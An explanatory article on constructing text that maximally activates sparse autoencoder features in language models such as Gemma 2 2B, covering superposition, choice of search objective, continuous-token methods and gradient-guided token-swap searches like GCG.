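# Finding text that maximally activates a sparse autoencoder feature

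## Sparse autoencoder features and the idea of constructing an input

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a language model to split that activity into thousands of separate units called features. Each feature responds to something in the text that the model is processing, such as a word or a topic. Training leaves the features unlabelled, so someone has to work out afterwards what each one responds to. One way is to construct a text that activates the feature as strongly as possible, and then read it. The technique comes from research on image networks, where it is called feature visualisation.

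### Tokens, embeddings and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are common words, pieces of rarer words, punctuation marks and similar units from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up a vector for each token, called the token's embedding. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, has become the usual model for testing searches of this kind. It has a vocabulary of 256,128 tokens, and each embedding has 2,304 numbers, according to *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026).

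Gemma, like nearly all current language models, is a transformer. The vector for each token passes through a stack of layers, 26 in this case. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each layer as reading from this vector and adding its result back in. The running vector is called the residual stream, and at any depth it is the sum of the token's embedding and everything earlier layers have added. Attention layers carry information between positions, and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers transform the vector at each position separately. Partway up the stack, the vector at one token therefore also holds information about the tokens before it. Information flows only forwards along the text, so changing a token can alter the residual stream at that position and later ones, but not at earlier ones.

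### Why single neurons are poor units

A neuron, a single entry in the hidden layer of an MLP, can respond to several unrelated kinds of text, which makes it hard to describe briefly even though it seems the natural unit to interpret. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons and found one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

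A leading explanation is superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, argue that a network can store more patterns than it has neurons if each pattern gets its own direction in the space of activations and the directions are nearly at right angles. Because the directions are not exactly at right angles, the patterns interfere, so when one is present, others seem slightly present too. This does little harm if every pattern is rare, because two seldom occur together. They demonstrated this in toy networks that had to fit five artificial patterns into two dimensions. The networks kept only the two most important patterns when the patterns occurred often, but stored extra ones, in directions that were not at right angles, when the patterns were rare. That large language models do the same remains a hypothesis.

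Bricken and colleagues show with a small calculation that neurons can end up with several meanings even without such crowding. Suppose a network has a single on-off neuron, and four patterns, A to D, occur equally often and each determine the next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the network predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise splits its prediction evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the network splits its prediction between two tokens every time, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training on next-token prediction therefore favours the neuron with two meanings.

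The residual stream does not have neurons in this sense. Its individual coordinates have no special status, because rotating the whole space and adjusting the matrices that read from it and write to it would give a model with identical behaviour. Anything worth interpreting there will be a direction that researchers first have to find.

### What a sparse autoencoder computes

A sparse autoencoder finds such directions by learning to rebuild the model's vectors from a long list of numbers, most of them zero. For a vector x from the residual stream it computes

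x̂ = W_dec f(W_enc x + b_enc) + b_dec

where x̂ is the reconstruction. The matrix W_enc has one row per feature, the feature's encoder direction. Multiplying that row with x and adding the feature's entry in the bias b_enc gives the pre-activation, which is large when x points along the encoder direction. The function f then sets low values to zero. In the simplest case it is a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero; other autoencoders use a different cut-off. The result is the feature's activation, f_i(x) for feature i. The matrix W_dec has one column per feature, the decoder direction v_i, so with M features the same equation reads

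x̂ = b_dec + f_1(x) v_1 + f_2(x) v_2 + … + f_M(x) v_M

Training adjusts the matrices and biases to reduce the squared error between x and x̂ and, in the original recipe, the sum of the activations. The penalty on activations makes the autoencoder sparse because it discourages the use of many features at once. Bricken and colleagues trained on eight billion activation vectors and tried dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features for the same 512 neurons. Gemma Scope, a public collection, includes autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B with about 16,000 features for each layer's residual stream, or roughly seven features per dimension of the vector.

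A feature is one unit of the autoencoder's hidden layer. It has an encoder direction and a bias, which determine its activation, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction when active. Its activation at each token position is a single number, usually zero. Researchers hope that each feature responds to only one pattern, but nothing guarantees this, because training optimizes for accurate reconstruction with few active features and not for whether humans can understand them. Bricken and colleagues are agnostic about whether features are real components of the model or a convenient description after the fact.

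### Reading a feature from a corpus

To interpret a feature, researchers usually run the model over a large corpus, record the feature's activation at every token, sort the passages by their highest activation, and look for what the top passages share. The feature's highest activation in the corpus is called the dataset maximum. One scan of the corpus covers every feature of the autoencoder, because the encoder computes all their activations together.

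EleutherAI (2024), a research group that built open tools for explaining features, gives an example in which the tokens that strongly activate a feature are marked. The marked phrases are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", and a reader soon guesses that the feature responds to idioms. With thousands or millions of features, people use a language model to guess what each one responds to. EleutherAI put the cost of explaining 1.5 million features of GPT-2, a small older model, at about $1,300.

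In EleutherAI's tests, explanations written from the top examples alone were too narrow, and those written from examples across the whole range of activations better predicted where the feature fires. This is a concern for corpus scans, which often keep only the top examples, and a greater one for a method that aims at the very top of the range.

A list of examples also does not show which part of each example activates the feature. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) describes this problem for images. If a unit responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, the photograph does not show whether the unit is responding to the bird or the branch.

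### Constructing images

Difficulties of this sort led Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, to ask why anyone should restrict the search to images that already exist. They restated the job as an optimisation problem. If h(x) is the activation of a unit for the image x, the image to find is

x* = argmax h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

The constraint fixes the overall size of the pixel values. Without it, a search could raise the activation of many units just by scaling up those values.

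Their procedure starts from random pixels. It computes the gradient of the activation with respect to every pixel, which is how much the activation would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. It then adjusts all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the activation, rescales the image to the average norm of the dataset, and repeats until the activation stops rising. On small networks trained on handwritten digits and patches of natural images, most of nine random starts led to roughly the same picture. This surprised them because the activation of a unit in the third layer is a complicated function that could have many separate peaks.

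With larger image networks the plain procedure gives poor pictures. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, report that it produces noise and fine repeating textures to which the network responds strongly although nothing like them occurs in photographs. The remedy is a regulariser, a term or a constraint that keeps the image natural:

x* = argmax (h(x) − R(x))

Some regularisers penalise differences between neighbouring pixels. Others shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly before each step, so that only shapes robust to these changes remain. The strongest use a second network trained to model photographs. They give the most realistic pictures, but leave some doubt about what came from the network under study and what came from the second network. Olah and colleagues place all of these on a scale that runs from no regularisation, which yields adversarial noise,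 to picking real images from a dataset.

Even a clear optimised image can mislead about what a neuron responds to. One of their images, with eyes and downward-curving edges, suggested a neuron that detects the tops of dogs' heads. When they optimised several images together and rewarded differences between them, some had no eyes and one had edges that curved upwards, which suggested the neuron responded to fur texture instead. Dataset examples supported this, including one of a spoon with a colour and texture similar to dog fur. Another neuron responded to cats, foxes and cars.

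### Why text is harder

Gradient ascent needs an input that can change a little at a time. In *What does BERT dream of?*, Bäuerle and Wexler (2020) tried to apply the technique to the language model BERT, and they use colours to explain why text makes this difficult. A pixel can change from green to red in small steps, each of them a valid colour, but there are no tokens between the words "green" and "red".

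Embeddings are continuous, so one could move the embedding vectors along the gradient and replace each with the closest token embedding at the end, but this may not preserve the activation. Only 256,128 points in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space are token embeddings, and an optimised vector will generally land far from all of them. Tokens with similar embeddings can also produce different activations. For one BERT neuron that the word "for" strongly activated, Bäuerle and Wexler found that none of the tokens they displayed as its closest neighbours ranked among the thirty most activating words in that position. Early attempts to use a weighted average of tokens instead of choosing a single one had mixed results, and later methods mostly use real tokens, swapping or adding them one at a time.

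### The case for constructing text

Scanning a corpus works and text is hard to optimise, so constructing an input needs a justification. The two papers that argue for it most directly are *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024), which describes a search for text that activates neurons, and *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026), which covers sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B. Their reasons are best treated as claims to test.

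A search might find triggers that a corpus contains rarely or not at all. Thompson and colleagues describe a neuron in the model Pythia 12B that responds to "for example" and "i.e." Using their search, they found that the misspelling "exmaple" also activates it, and that "i.e. for example" activates it more than either phrase alone. Finding the misspelling in a corpus would take a large scan, and hardly anyone writes the combination. Cardoso and colleagues also point out that the corpora researchers scan are usually smaller than the model's training data. Odd triggers do not necessarily help to explain a feature, however. Thompson and colleagues warn that the prompts with the highest activation may not represent how a neuron typically behaves.

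Constructed text might also separate patterns that occur together in the corpus. If every top passage for a feature is about law and in French, reading more such passages will not show which of the two matters. A search can combine legal vocabulary with English, or French with cooking. It is not rewarded for adding or removing tokens that leave the activation unchanged, so irrelevant tokens may remain in the result. A constructed text does cause its high activation, which a correlation across a corpus cannot establish, but identifying the tokens responsible takes further tests.

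Whether searching for an input takes less compute than scanning a corpus depends on how many features one wants to interpret. Let C be the compute needed to scan the corpus and s the compute needed for one search. Searching for k features takes ks, while the scan takes about C whether k is one or ten thousand, so searching takes less compute only when k is below C/s. For Gemma Scope, searching saves little in practice because the website Neuronpedia already publishes dataset examples for its features. The saving is more likely to matter for a newly trained autoencoder, or for a combination of features that no one has scanned for.

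### The task

Let V be the vocabulary and t = (t_1, …, t_n) a prompt of n tokens. Write x(t) for the residual-stream vector that the model produces for t, at the layer and the token position where the autoencoder is applied. The task is to find

t* = argmax f_i(x(t)), over all t in Vⁿ

so that, among all sequences of n tokens, t* gives feature i its highest activation. Fixing the length plays a part like that of the fixed norm for images, since it keeps the search space finite.

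Finite does not mean small. Gemma 2 took over the vocabulary size of the first Gemma models, which inherited a vocabulary built for a large number of languages from Google's Gemini, according to *Gemma* (2024). With one position there are 256,128 prompts, and a computer can try them all. With two there are about 66 billion. With ten, the length that Cardoso and colleagues used, the count is

256,128¹⁰ ≈ 1.2 × 10⁵⁴

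Trying every ten-token prompt would take more than 10²⁷ times the age of the universe, even at a billion prompts per second. Changing just one token in a given ten-token prompt can produce about 2.6 million different prompts, and each needs its own run through the model. Most of the methods that Cardoso and colleagues compared generate 32 candidates per round of search.

No practical search of this kind can therefore prove that it has found t*. The activation a search reaches and the dataset maximum are both lower bounds on the true maximum. A low final value may mean that no text of that length activates the feature more strongly, or that the search missed one that does.

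## Choosing the quantity to maximise

The expression f_i(x(t)) leaves several choices open. The encoder computes a pre-activation and then an activation, and the search can maximise either. A ten-token prompt has ten residual-stream vectors at each layer, so the search needs a rule for which to use. Other choices are the prompt's length and whether to put fixed text before it. Different choices can lead to different texts for the same feature, and the scores may not be comparable.

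### Pre-activation or activation

Gemma Scope uses a JumpReLU instead of a plain ReLU. Each feature has a threshold θ, and its activation equals its pre-activation z when z is above θ and zero otherwise. A TopK autoencoder has no fixed threshold. At each token, it keeps the k largest pre-activations across all features and sets the rest to zero.

All of these functions leave a search without guidance while the feature is off. Gradient-based methods estimate how much each token swap would change the target, which is why Thompson and colleagues require a target that is differentiable with respect to the tokens. When the feature is off, a small change in x leaves the activation at zero, so the gradient is zero and every swap gets the same estimate. Methods without gradients compare candidates by score, so they can't rank candidates that all score zero.

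Most texts leave most features off. The benchmark *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) classes a Gemma Scope feature as low in density if it is active on fewer than 0.1% of tokens. If a search generates 32 candidates per round, and each has a 0.1% chance of activating such a feature, about 97% of rounds will produce no candidate that activates it.

The pre-activation avoids this problem because it changes with x even far below the threshold, so a prompt with z = −2 scores higher than one with z = −7. With a ReLU or JumpReLU, the pre-activation and the activation are equal above the threshold, so the same prompt maximises both as long as some prompt activates the feature. It therefore makes sense to search on the pre-activation and report the activation.

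With TopK, the text with the highest pre-activation may not activate the feature at all, because a feature is on only if its pre-activation is among the k largest. Suppose k = 2. One text gives the target feature a pre-activation of 3, but two other features have 5 and 4, so the target's activation is zero. Another text gives the target only 2, but no other feature exceeds 1, so its activation is 2. A search that maximises the pre-activation would choose the first text. One should therefore run the full encoder on the candidates and keep the best one that activates the feature.

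An invented example with three dimensions shows what can raise a pre-activation. Let the encoder row be (0.6, 0, 0.8), the bias −1 and the JumpReLU threshold 1.5. For x = (1, 2, 1),

z = 0.6 × 1 + 0 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 − 1 = 0.4

which is below the threshold, so the activation is zero. Doubling the input to (2, 4, 2) gives z = 2.8 − 1 = 1.8, and the feature fires. The direction of the vector has not changed at all, only its length. In fact no vector of the original length can activate this feature. That length is √6, about 2.45, so even a vector pointing straight along the encoder row would only reach 2.45 − 1 = 1.45.

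A search can therefore raise its score by turning the residual vector towards the encoder direction or by making it longer. The extra length may have little to do with the pattern the feature responds to. When Thompson and colleagues maximised alignment with random directions in Pythia 12B, they first normalised the residual stream by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation, which limits how much a search can gain from length. Some autoencoders have a similar step built in. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's autoencoders for GPT-2 rescale each token's vector before encoding it. Gemma Scope's training inputs have a mean squared length of one, but some tokens can still have much longer vectors than others.

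It is not always clear which quantity a paper reports. Graham and colleagues divide each score by the feature's dataset maximum, and some of their results are negative, down to −4.36 for one of their own methods. An activation after a ReLU or a positive threshold cannot be negative, so these scores must come from an earlier step in the computation. One of their dataset examples scores 35.38, although no dataset example should score above 1. The numerator and denominator probably measure different quantities, or the same quantity in different contexts. This affects the size of the ratios more than the ranking of methods on a given feature, since all methods share the same denominator.

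### Encoder or decoder direction

A search can maximise the residual vector's dot product with either the feature's encoder direction or its decoder direction. In the autoencoders that Delisle and Tan trained, the encoder starts as a copy of the decoder, but the two diverge because training updates them separately.

In 2024 researchers applied Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), a search method Thompson and colleagues had developed for neurons, to sparse autoencoder features in GPT-2 and Gemma 1 2B. For Gemma they maximised the dot product of the residual stream with the decoder direction, without the bias or any scaling factor. This puts all features on the same scale, which makes it easier to choose settings such as the weight of the fluency penalty, a term that lowers the score of unnatural text. But it also means the scores cannot be compared with the activations on Neuronpedia.

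The target's scale matters. Thompson and colleagues chose their settings for a target about the same size as the fluency term, and warn that other targets need different settings or rescaling. Cardoso and colleagues found that the highest dataset activations are typically much larger in later layers of Gemma 2 2B. If a dataset maximum is available, dividing the encoder's output by it solves the scale problem without switching to the decoder.

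Decoder directions overlap, so a search that maximises the dot product with one feature's decoder direction can score highly on text that activates other features instead. For example, suppose feature 1 has decoder direction (1, 0) and feature 2 has (0.6, 0.8). If only feature 2 is present, with strength 5, then x = (3, 4). The dot product of x with feature 1's decoder direction is 3, although feature 1 is absent. An encoder row of (1, −0.75) for feature 1 corrects for the overlap, since it gives 0 for this x and still gives 1 for feature 1's own decoder direction. With far more features than dimensions, no encoder row can cancel every overlap, but training can reduce the most harmful ones.

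This choice may explain some results of the 2024 experiments. For a feature that fires on "hmm", the optimised text contained the fragment "unwarran", which the feature's decoder direction makes the model more likely to predict as the next token. For a feature that fires on repeated tokens, one of the top prompts contained "shenan", which did not repeat. The researchers suspected that the search had picked a token the feature promotes in the model's output rather than one it responds to.

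The decoder direction is the better target for some questions. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied Gemma Scope features that are active on more than 10% of tokens. Some of them track how far a token is from the start of its sentence, paragraph or text. To find these, they projected the residual vectors from 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens each onto the decoder directions, ignoring the activation threshold. They suspected that the direction itself encodes the token's position, whether or not the feature is active.

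The search should maximise the residual stream's projection onto a direction if the goal is to learn what raises that projection, and the encoder's pre-activation if the goal is to learn what activates the feature. For very dense features, it is also worth minimising the projection. Sun and colleagues found that these features tend to come in pairs with nearly opposite encoder and decoder directions, so text that makes the projection strongly negative should activate the other feature in the pair.

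### Last token, maximum or mean

Cardoso and colleagues maximise the activation at the last token of the prompt. Every token can then influence the target, but the prompt has to end on a token where the feature fires. They describe a hypothetical feature that fires only on the token "foo". A search that only adds tokens at the end has to add another "foo" each time or lose the activation, so it ends up with "foo foo foo". A better prompt might keep a single "foo" at the end and improve the words before it, so their method also inserts tokens in the middle.

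If the target is the highest activation at any token, the peak can fall anywhere in the prompt. Tokens after the peak cannot affect it, so the gradient of the target with respect to them is zero. These tokens are left over from the starting prompt or result from optimising the fluency penalty, and readers should cut them before interpreting the text.

Maximising a feature's mean activation over all tokens favours a different kind of text than maximising its highest activation. For example, activations of (0, 0, 12, 0) on four tokens have a maximum of 12 and a mean of 3, while for (4, 4, 4, 4) both are 4. The text with the single spike therefore scores higher on the maximum but lower on the mean.

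Graham and colleagues optimised text for either the maximum or the mean activation of 102 Gemma Scope features, and the mean gave worse results. They scored each run by the quantity it had optimised and counted only outputs within a set range of fluency. Plain EPO beat the dataset examples on about 96% of features with the maximum and 67% with the mean. For EPO-Inpainting, a variant in which a second model periodically rewrites parts of the prompt, the share fell from 97% to 50%. Graham and colleagues recommend the maximum, partly because Neuronpedia selects its examples by maximum activation.

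When the searches maximised the mean activation, the best EPO prompt for each feature had a median score of 4.1, where 1 would equal the dataset reference. But the scores ranged from about −120 to 651. Graham and colleagues note that the top dataset examples often have a low mean activation, and dividing by a number close to zero produces such extreme ratios.

The mean also depends on how long the text is. If a feature reaches 12 on one token of a 128-token passage and is off everywhere else, its mean is about 0.09. With the same single peak in a ten-token prompt, its mean is 1.2, roughly thirteen times as high.

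Another problem with averaging pre-activations is that the mean can rise even when the peak falls, because it includes tokens on which the feature remains off. For example, pre-activations of (−6, −6, 12) have a mean of 0, while (−1, −1, 10) have a mean of 2.7, so a search that maximises the mean would choose the second set despite its lower peak. Graham and colleagues report negative scores, which suggests that their mean included negative pre-activations, though they do not give this as the reason for the poor results. Averaging activations instead avoids this problem but brings back the zero gradients.

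Even so, the mean suits a feature that responds to a property of the whole text, such as its being in French. To measure how concentrated a feature is, Cardoso and colleagues take its top dataset examples, divide the highest activation in each by the sum of all activations in it, and average the results. This gives 1 for the spike of 12 above and 0.25 for the even spread. The last token or the maximum suits a feature that scores close to 1. If the score is very low, the mean is at least worth trying, preferably with all texts cut to the same length.

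### The length and beginning of the prompt

Thompson and colleagues use prompts of 12 tokens and Cardoso and colleagues use 10. The 2024 experiments on Gemma used 20, and the tasks in *ContextBench* range from 10 to 100. A short prompt may not have room for the pattern that activates the feature. For example, a feature that responds to a repeated phrase needs space for the phrase twice with something in between. But going from 10 tokens to 20 doubles the number of possible single-token changes. Running the same search at two lengths is an easy way to check whether the shorter one is enough. If the longer prompts reach much higher activations, the short ones were probably too short.

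In the 2024 experiments, a few odd fragments, including " increa", " secon" and " maneu", dominated the beginnings of the prompts optimised for Gemma. Input to Gemma, as to many models, normally starts with a special start-of-text token, and Gemma's predictions for what comes directly after that token were concentrated on these fragments. Turning off the part of the search that samples tokens from the model's own predictions did not help, because the fluency penalty also favoured the fragments. The researchers then put Gemma's usual chat prefix in front of every prompt: the start token, a marker that opens the user's turn, and the word "user". After that, the first tokens made sense but were not diverse.

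A prefix of this kind is a reasonable fix for a model trained on chats, but it changes the target of the search to text that activates the feature at the start of a user's message. Any comparison with dataset examples should account for this, since those examples usually come from ordinary documents.

The start token can also have an extremely long residual vector, because a few of its values are unusually large. These values, called massive activations, occur in a few dimensions and at a few token positions, often the first. They help other tokens direct spare attention where it does no harm. Delisle and Tan measured how much massive activations distort sparse autoencoders in ten models. In the middle layers, a single direction accounts for 70% to 99.9% of the variance of the residual stream. Only 1.4% of tokens in GPT-2, 2.9% in Pythia 1.4B and 1.9% in Qwen 2.5 7B have very long vectors.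 Delisle and Tan's TopK autoencoders allow 64 features to be active, and on these tokens about 63 of them go towards reconstructing that one direction.

Delisle and Tan ran no prompt searches, but their results have some consequences for one. Nothing precedes the start token, so its residual vector is the same for every prompt. If a search takes the maximum over all positions and the feature has a high value at the start token, editing the text changes the score only once another position exceeds that value. On later tokens with very long vectors, a feature whose encoder direction overlaps the dominant direction may fire because of length alone, as in the three-dimensional example. With a TopK autoencoder, the features that reconstruct the dominant direction can instead take nearly all the places, leaving the target off despite a high pre-activation.

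Dropping the start token does not work in every model. In Gemma 2 2B, it reduces the dominant direction's share of the variance from 77% to 9%. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share is 97% with the start token and 98% without it. With the start token, nearly all of the share comes from the first position, and excluding that position from the calculation lowers it to 3%. Without the start token, excluding the first position lowers the share only to 91%, because tokens later in the text now have the extreme vectors, which is worse for a search.

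It is safer to keep the start token but ignore the feature's value there. One should also compare the length of the residual vector at the token where the feature peaks with the median length in ordinary text. If an autoencoder's training data excluded extremely long vectors, a high activation on one is weak evidence about the feature. Qwen Scope, a set of autoencoders for Alibaba's models, was trained on data filtered this way, but its cut-off was not published. The exact cut-off for rejecting a prompt may matter little. Delisle and Tan tried 5, 10 and 20 times the median length, and at the early and middle layers each cut-off removed about 0.8% of vectors.

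### Two features at once

A search can also look for text that activates two features together. This may show how two patterns combine, or whether they can occur on the same token at all. The obvious target is the sum of the two activations, a + b, but a search can maximise a sum by raising one feature and ignoring the other. The 2024 experiments tried the sum, the minimum and the maximum before settling on the L0.1 norm:

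L = (a^0.1 + b^0.1)^10

Strictly speaking this is not a norm, because the exponent is below one, but it has the useful property of rewarding balance. The following pairs of activations all have the same sum:

| Activations | Sum | Minimum | L0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) | 10 | 5 | 5,120 |
| (9, 1) | 10 | 1 | about 3,260 |
| (10, 0) | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Dividing the last column by 1,024 makes it easier to read. The scores become 5, about 3.2 and 0.01, close to the pairs' geometric means of 5, 3 and 0. Without the division, two equal activations score 1,024 times as much as either alone, so a fluency penalty set for a single feature has almost no influence.

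The formula still gives no gradient for a feature that is off. The 2024 version therefore added a constant to both values before applying a ReLU. With a constant of 2, values of 8 and −1 become 10 and 1 and score about 3,460, so the search has a gradient for raising the weaker feature. Values of 8 and −3 become 10 and 0 and score only 10. The ReLU keeps a very negative value for one feature from overwhelming the score.

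Cardoso and colleagues used the L0.1 norm to maximise pairs of features from layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, reading both features at the last token. They succeeded with three pairs. One combined a feature for the Marvel films with a feature for words like "bit" and "little", and the resulting prompt ends "Avengers is bits". Another combined a feature for magnets with one for the token "syn". The third combined the Marvel and magnet features and gave the most readable prompt, which contains the phrase "Stark magnet", after the character Tony Stark. They show the prompts but not the activations, so it is unclear how much activation each feature lost when the two were maximised together.

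Some pairs of features did not work. Cardoso and colleagues explain that two features may exclude each other if each fires on a narrow set of tokens, because one position can hold only one token. A pair is more likely to work when at least one feature responds to a broad context, as the Marvel and magnet features do. The earlier words can then provide that context while the last token activates the other feature.

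In the 2024 experiments, the researchers tried a harder pair of GPT-2 features, one for legalisation and one for Wonder Woman. They first spent a few minutes trying to write a text by hand that activated both on the same token, and failed. Their attempt ends "If cannabis was legalized Wonder-weed". The Wonder Woman feature fires on "Wonder-" and the legalisation feature on "weed", but neither token activates both. The search found a prompt that strongly activated both features on one token, though less than each can be activated alone, and only after the researchers had reduced the fluency penalty to a very low weight. If the target had used each feature's maximum separately, the handwritten text would have counted as a success. A search meant to show whether two patterns can combine should therefore score both features at the same token.

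## Searching with gradients

Backpropagation, which is used to train neural networks, can also compute how a feature's pre-activation would change if any token's embedding changed slightly. One backward pass gives this gradient for every position in the prompt. Early methods followed the gradient by treating the tokens as continuous, while most later ones use it only to decide which real tokens to try.

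### Making the tokens continuous

Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, compared several continuous methods on Imaginet, a model much smaller than today's. Imaginet consists of two recurrent networks that share word embeddings. One predicts the next word of an image caption, and the other predicts visual features of the image. Poerner and colleagues trained Imaginet on about 566,000 captions, then searched for five-word sequences that activate particular neurons.

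Gradient ascent directly on the embeddings did badly. The optimised vectors had an average cosine similarity of only 0.24 to the nearest real word's embedding, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction and 0 means they are at right angles.

An alternative is to optimise the choice of word. A one-hot vector has a 1 in the chosen word's position and 0 everywhere else, and multiplying it by the embedding matrix gives that word's embedding. If the entries can take other values, the product is a mixture of embeddings, which gradient ascent can adjust. A softmax function keeps the entries from becoming very large or negative by making them positive and sum to one. But the mixture may still spread its weight over many words, and the model was not trained on such mixtures.

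The version that worked adds noise and a temperature, and goes by the name of Gumbel-softmax. If p_w is the softmax weight of word w, the new weights are

softmax((log p_w + g_w) / τ), with g_w = −log(−log u_w)

where u_w is a random number between 0 and 1. With noise of this form, picking the word with the largest weight amounts to drawing a word at random according to p. The temperature τ controls how concentrated the mixture is. Ignoring the noise, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 stay the same at τ = 1 but become 0.98 and 0.02 at τ = 0.1. The search starts at a high temperature, where it can blend many words, and slowly lowers it until nearly all the weight at each position is on one word.

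Poerner and colleagues scored every method on real words, taking the nearest or highest-weighted word at each position. The Gumbel-softmax reached higher activations than a corpus search in both networks and at both layers they tested, while the other continuous methods were not competitive. For one neuron, the best sequence in the corpus was "pizza a sandwich and appetizers", with an activation of 48.44, while the optimised sequence, "fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas", reached 64.46. The search also showed that a neuron that seemed from its corpus examples to respond to horse racing responded to motorbikes as well.

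The same technique mostly failed on BERT, a far more complex model. Bäuerle and Wexler started each run from one of the ten sentences in a corpus that most activated the neuron. They tracked the activation of the mixture and the activation of the text formed by taking the highest-weighted token at each position. The mixture's activation was higher at first. The two values converged as the temperature fell, but often at a lower activation than the original sentence. In one successful run, the activation of the highest-weighted tokens rose from 0.0436 to 0.0570. They could not get such gains consistently, even when the search had to change only one word.

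A mixture of token embeddings can activate a neuron that none of the tokens activates alone. Suppose two tokens have the embeddings (2, 0) and (0, 2), and a neuron's activation is the product of the two coordinates. Each token alone gives 0, but an even mixture is (1, 1), which gives 1. Gradient ascent will favour the mixture, and the activation will disappear once lowering the temperature reduces the mixture to a single token.

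The search can also discard a good token too early. In one BERT sentence, trying every token in the vocabulary showed that "hands" activated the neuron most. But the search gave "hands" a very low weight while still blending tokens, and could not recover it later. It ended up choosing among the word fragments "pile", "gas" and "gles", none of which strongly activated the neuron.

Bäuerle and Wexler had some success with a different target. They recorded a whole layer's activations for one sentence, then started from random words and searched for text that reproduced those activations. This recovered much of the sentence, especially from early layers, so the optimiser could work. A whole layer gives the search many numbers to match instead of the one a single neuron provides.

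Gradient ascent can be tested directly on one-token prompts, because a computer can try every token. *Language Model Features*, a set of online experiments, tried all 50,257 tokens of the smallest GPT-2 in about two seconds. For the first four outputs of the first layer, the tokens that activated them most were "Pwr", "Claud", "Peb" and "View". Neither gradient ascent on the embedding nor a version with a softmax found any of them.

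In the same experiments, embedding search on Llama 7B returned the same words for an untrained model as for the trained one. For the outputs numbered 0, 1 and 2, it returned the tokens with the same numbers in Llama's vocabulary, so the words probably reflected how the outputs were numbered rather than anything the model had learned. Running the search on a model with random weights is an easy way to catch errors like this.

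*Automated feature labeling with token space gradient* still uses continuous tokens, but to find a one-word label for a feature instead of a text that activates it. A language model predicts from the label which tokens should activate the feature, and gradient descent adjusts a distribution over possible labels to improve the predictions. A penalty on spread-out distributions pushes the search towards a single token. For an artificial feature that is active on words for animals, the search settled on "animal" after several hundred steps.

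### Estimating the effect of a swap

One-hot vectors are also useful when the prompt stays made of real tokens. Let E be the embedding matrix, with one row E_w for each token w, and let o_p be the one-hot vector for position p. The embedding at that position is o_p E. Let F be the target, for example the feature's pre-activation, and let g_p be the gradient of F with respect to the embedding at position p. By the chain rule, the gradient of F with respect to the one-hot entry for token w is

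∂F/∂o_{p,w} = E_w · g_p

Swapping token a for token b changes the one-hot vector in two places: the entry for a goes from 1 to 0, and the entry for b goes from 0 to 1. If F were a straight-line function of these entries, the swap would change it by

(E_b − E_a) · g_p

This is the token-swap estimate. Multiplying g_p by the whole matrix E gives the estimates for all 256,128 tokens at position p, up to a constant. Doing this at each position of a ten-token prompt estimates all 2.6 million possible swaps with one forward and one backward pass.

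The estimate comes from *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), which used it to fool text classifiers by changing single characters. In one news sentence, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the classifier's prediction from "World" with 57% confidence to "Sci/Tech" with 95% confidence. To change several characters, *HotFlip* recomputed the gradient after each change, because the estimates apply only to the text used to compute the gradient.

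*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) applied the estimate to language models to find prompts that draw out what a model knows. The method shortlists the tokens with the highest estimates at a position, runs the model with each one, and keeps the best. Making the shortlist takes little compute because multiplying by E takes as many operations as the model's last step, which scores every token as a possible continuation. *AutoPrompt* leaves out the term E_a · g_p. This does not affect the order of candidates at one position, since they all replace the same token, but it matters when comparing swaps at different positions.

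The need to run the model on the shortlist is clear from a small invented example. Suppose a prompt has one token, embeddings have two dimensions, and the target for an embedding (u, v) is

F = 5u − u² + v

The current token, A, has the embedding (1, 1), so F = 5 − 1 + 1 = 5. The gradient is (5 − 2u, 1), which at A is (3, 1). For token B, with the embedding (5, 1), the difference from A is (4, 0) and the estimated change is 3 × 4 + 1 × 0 = 12. The same calculation for two more tokens gives:

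| New token | Embedding | Estimated change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | (5, 1) | +12 | −4 |
| C | (2, 3) | +5 | +4 |
| D | (0, 2) | −2 | −3 |

B has the highest estimate, but swapping it in lowers the target from 5 to 1. C has the second-highest estimate and raises the target to 9. The estimate correctly rules out D, and a search that runs the model on the two candidates with the highest estimates will choose C.

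### The search loop

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which came from adversarial testing of chat models, turns the estimate into a complete search. Thompson and colleagues and Cardoso and colleagues both describe how to use it for feature visualisation. With the settings that Cardoso and colleagues chose, each round works as follows:

1. Run the current ten-token prompt through the model, compute the target, and backpropagate to the one-hot vectors. This gives an estimate for every token at every position.
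2. At each position, shortlist the 512 tokens with the highest estimates.
3. Pick a position at random and replace its token with a random one from that position's shortlist. Do this repeatedly to create 32 candidates, each of which differs from the current prompt by one token.
4. Run the candidates through the model and compute the target for each.
5. Make the best candidate the current prompt and begin the next round.

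Cardoso and colleagues ran 50 rounds on six prompts in parallel and took the highest activation any of them reached. The prompts do not interact, which matters because the result depends strongly on the starting prompt.

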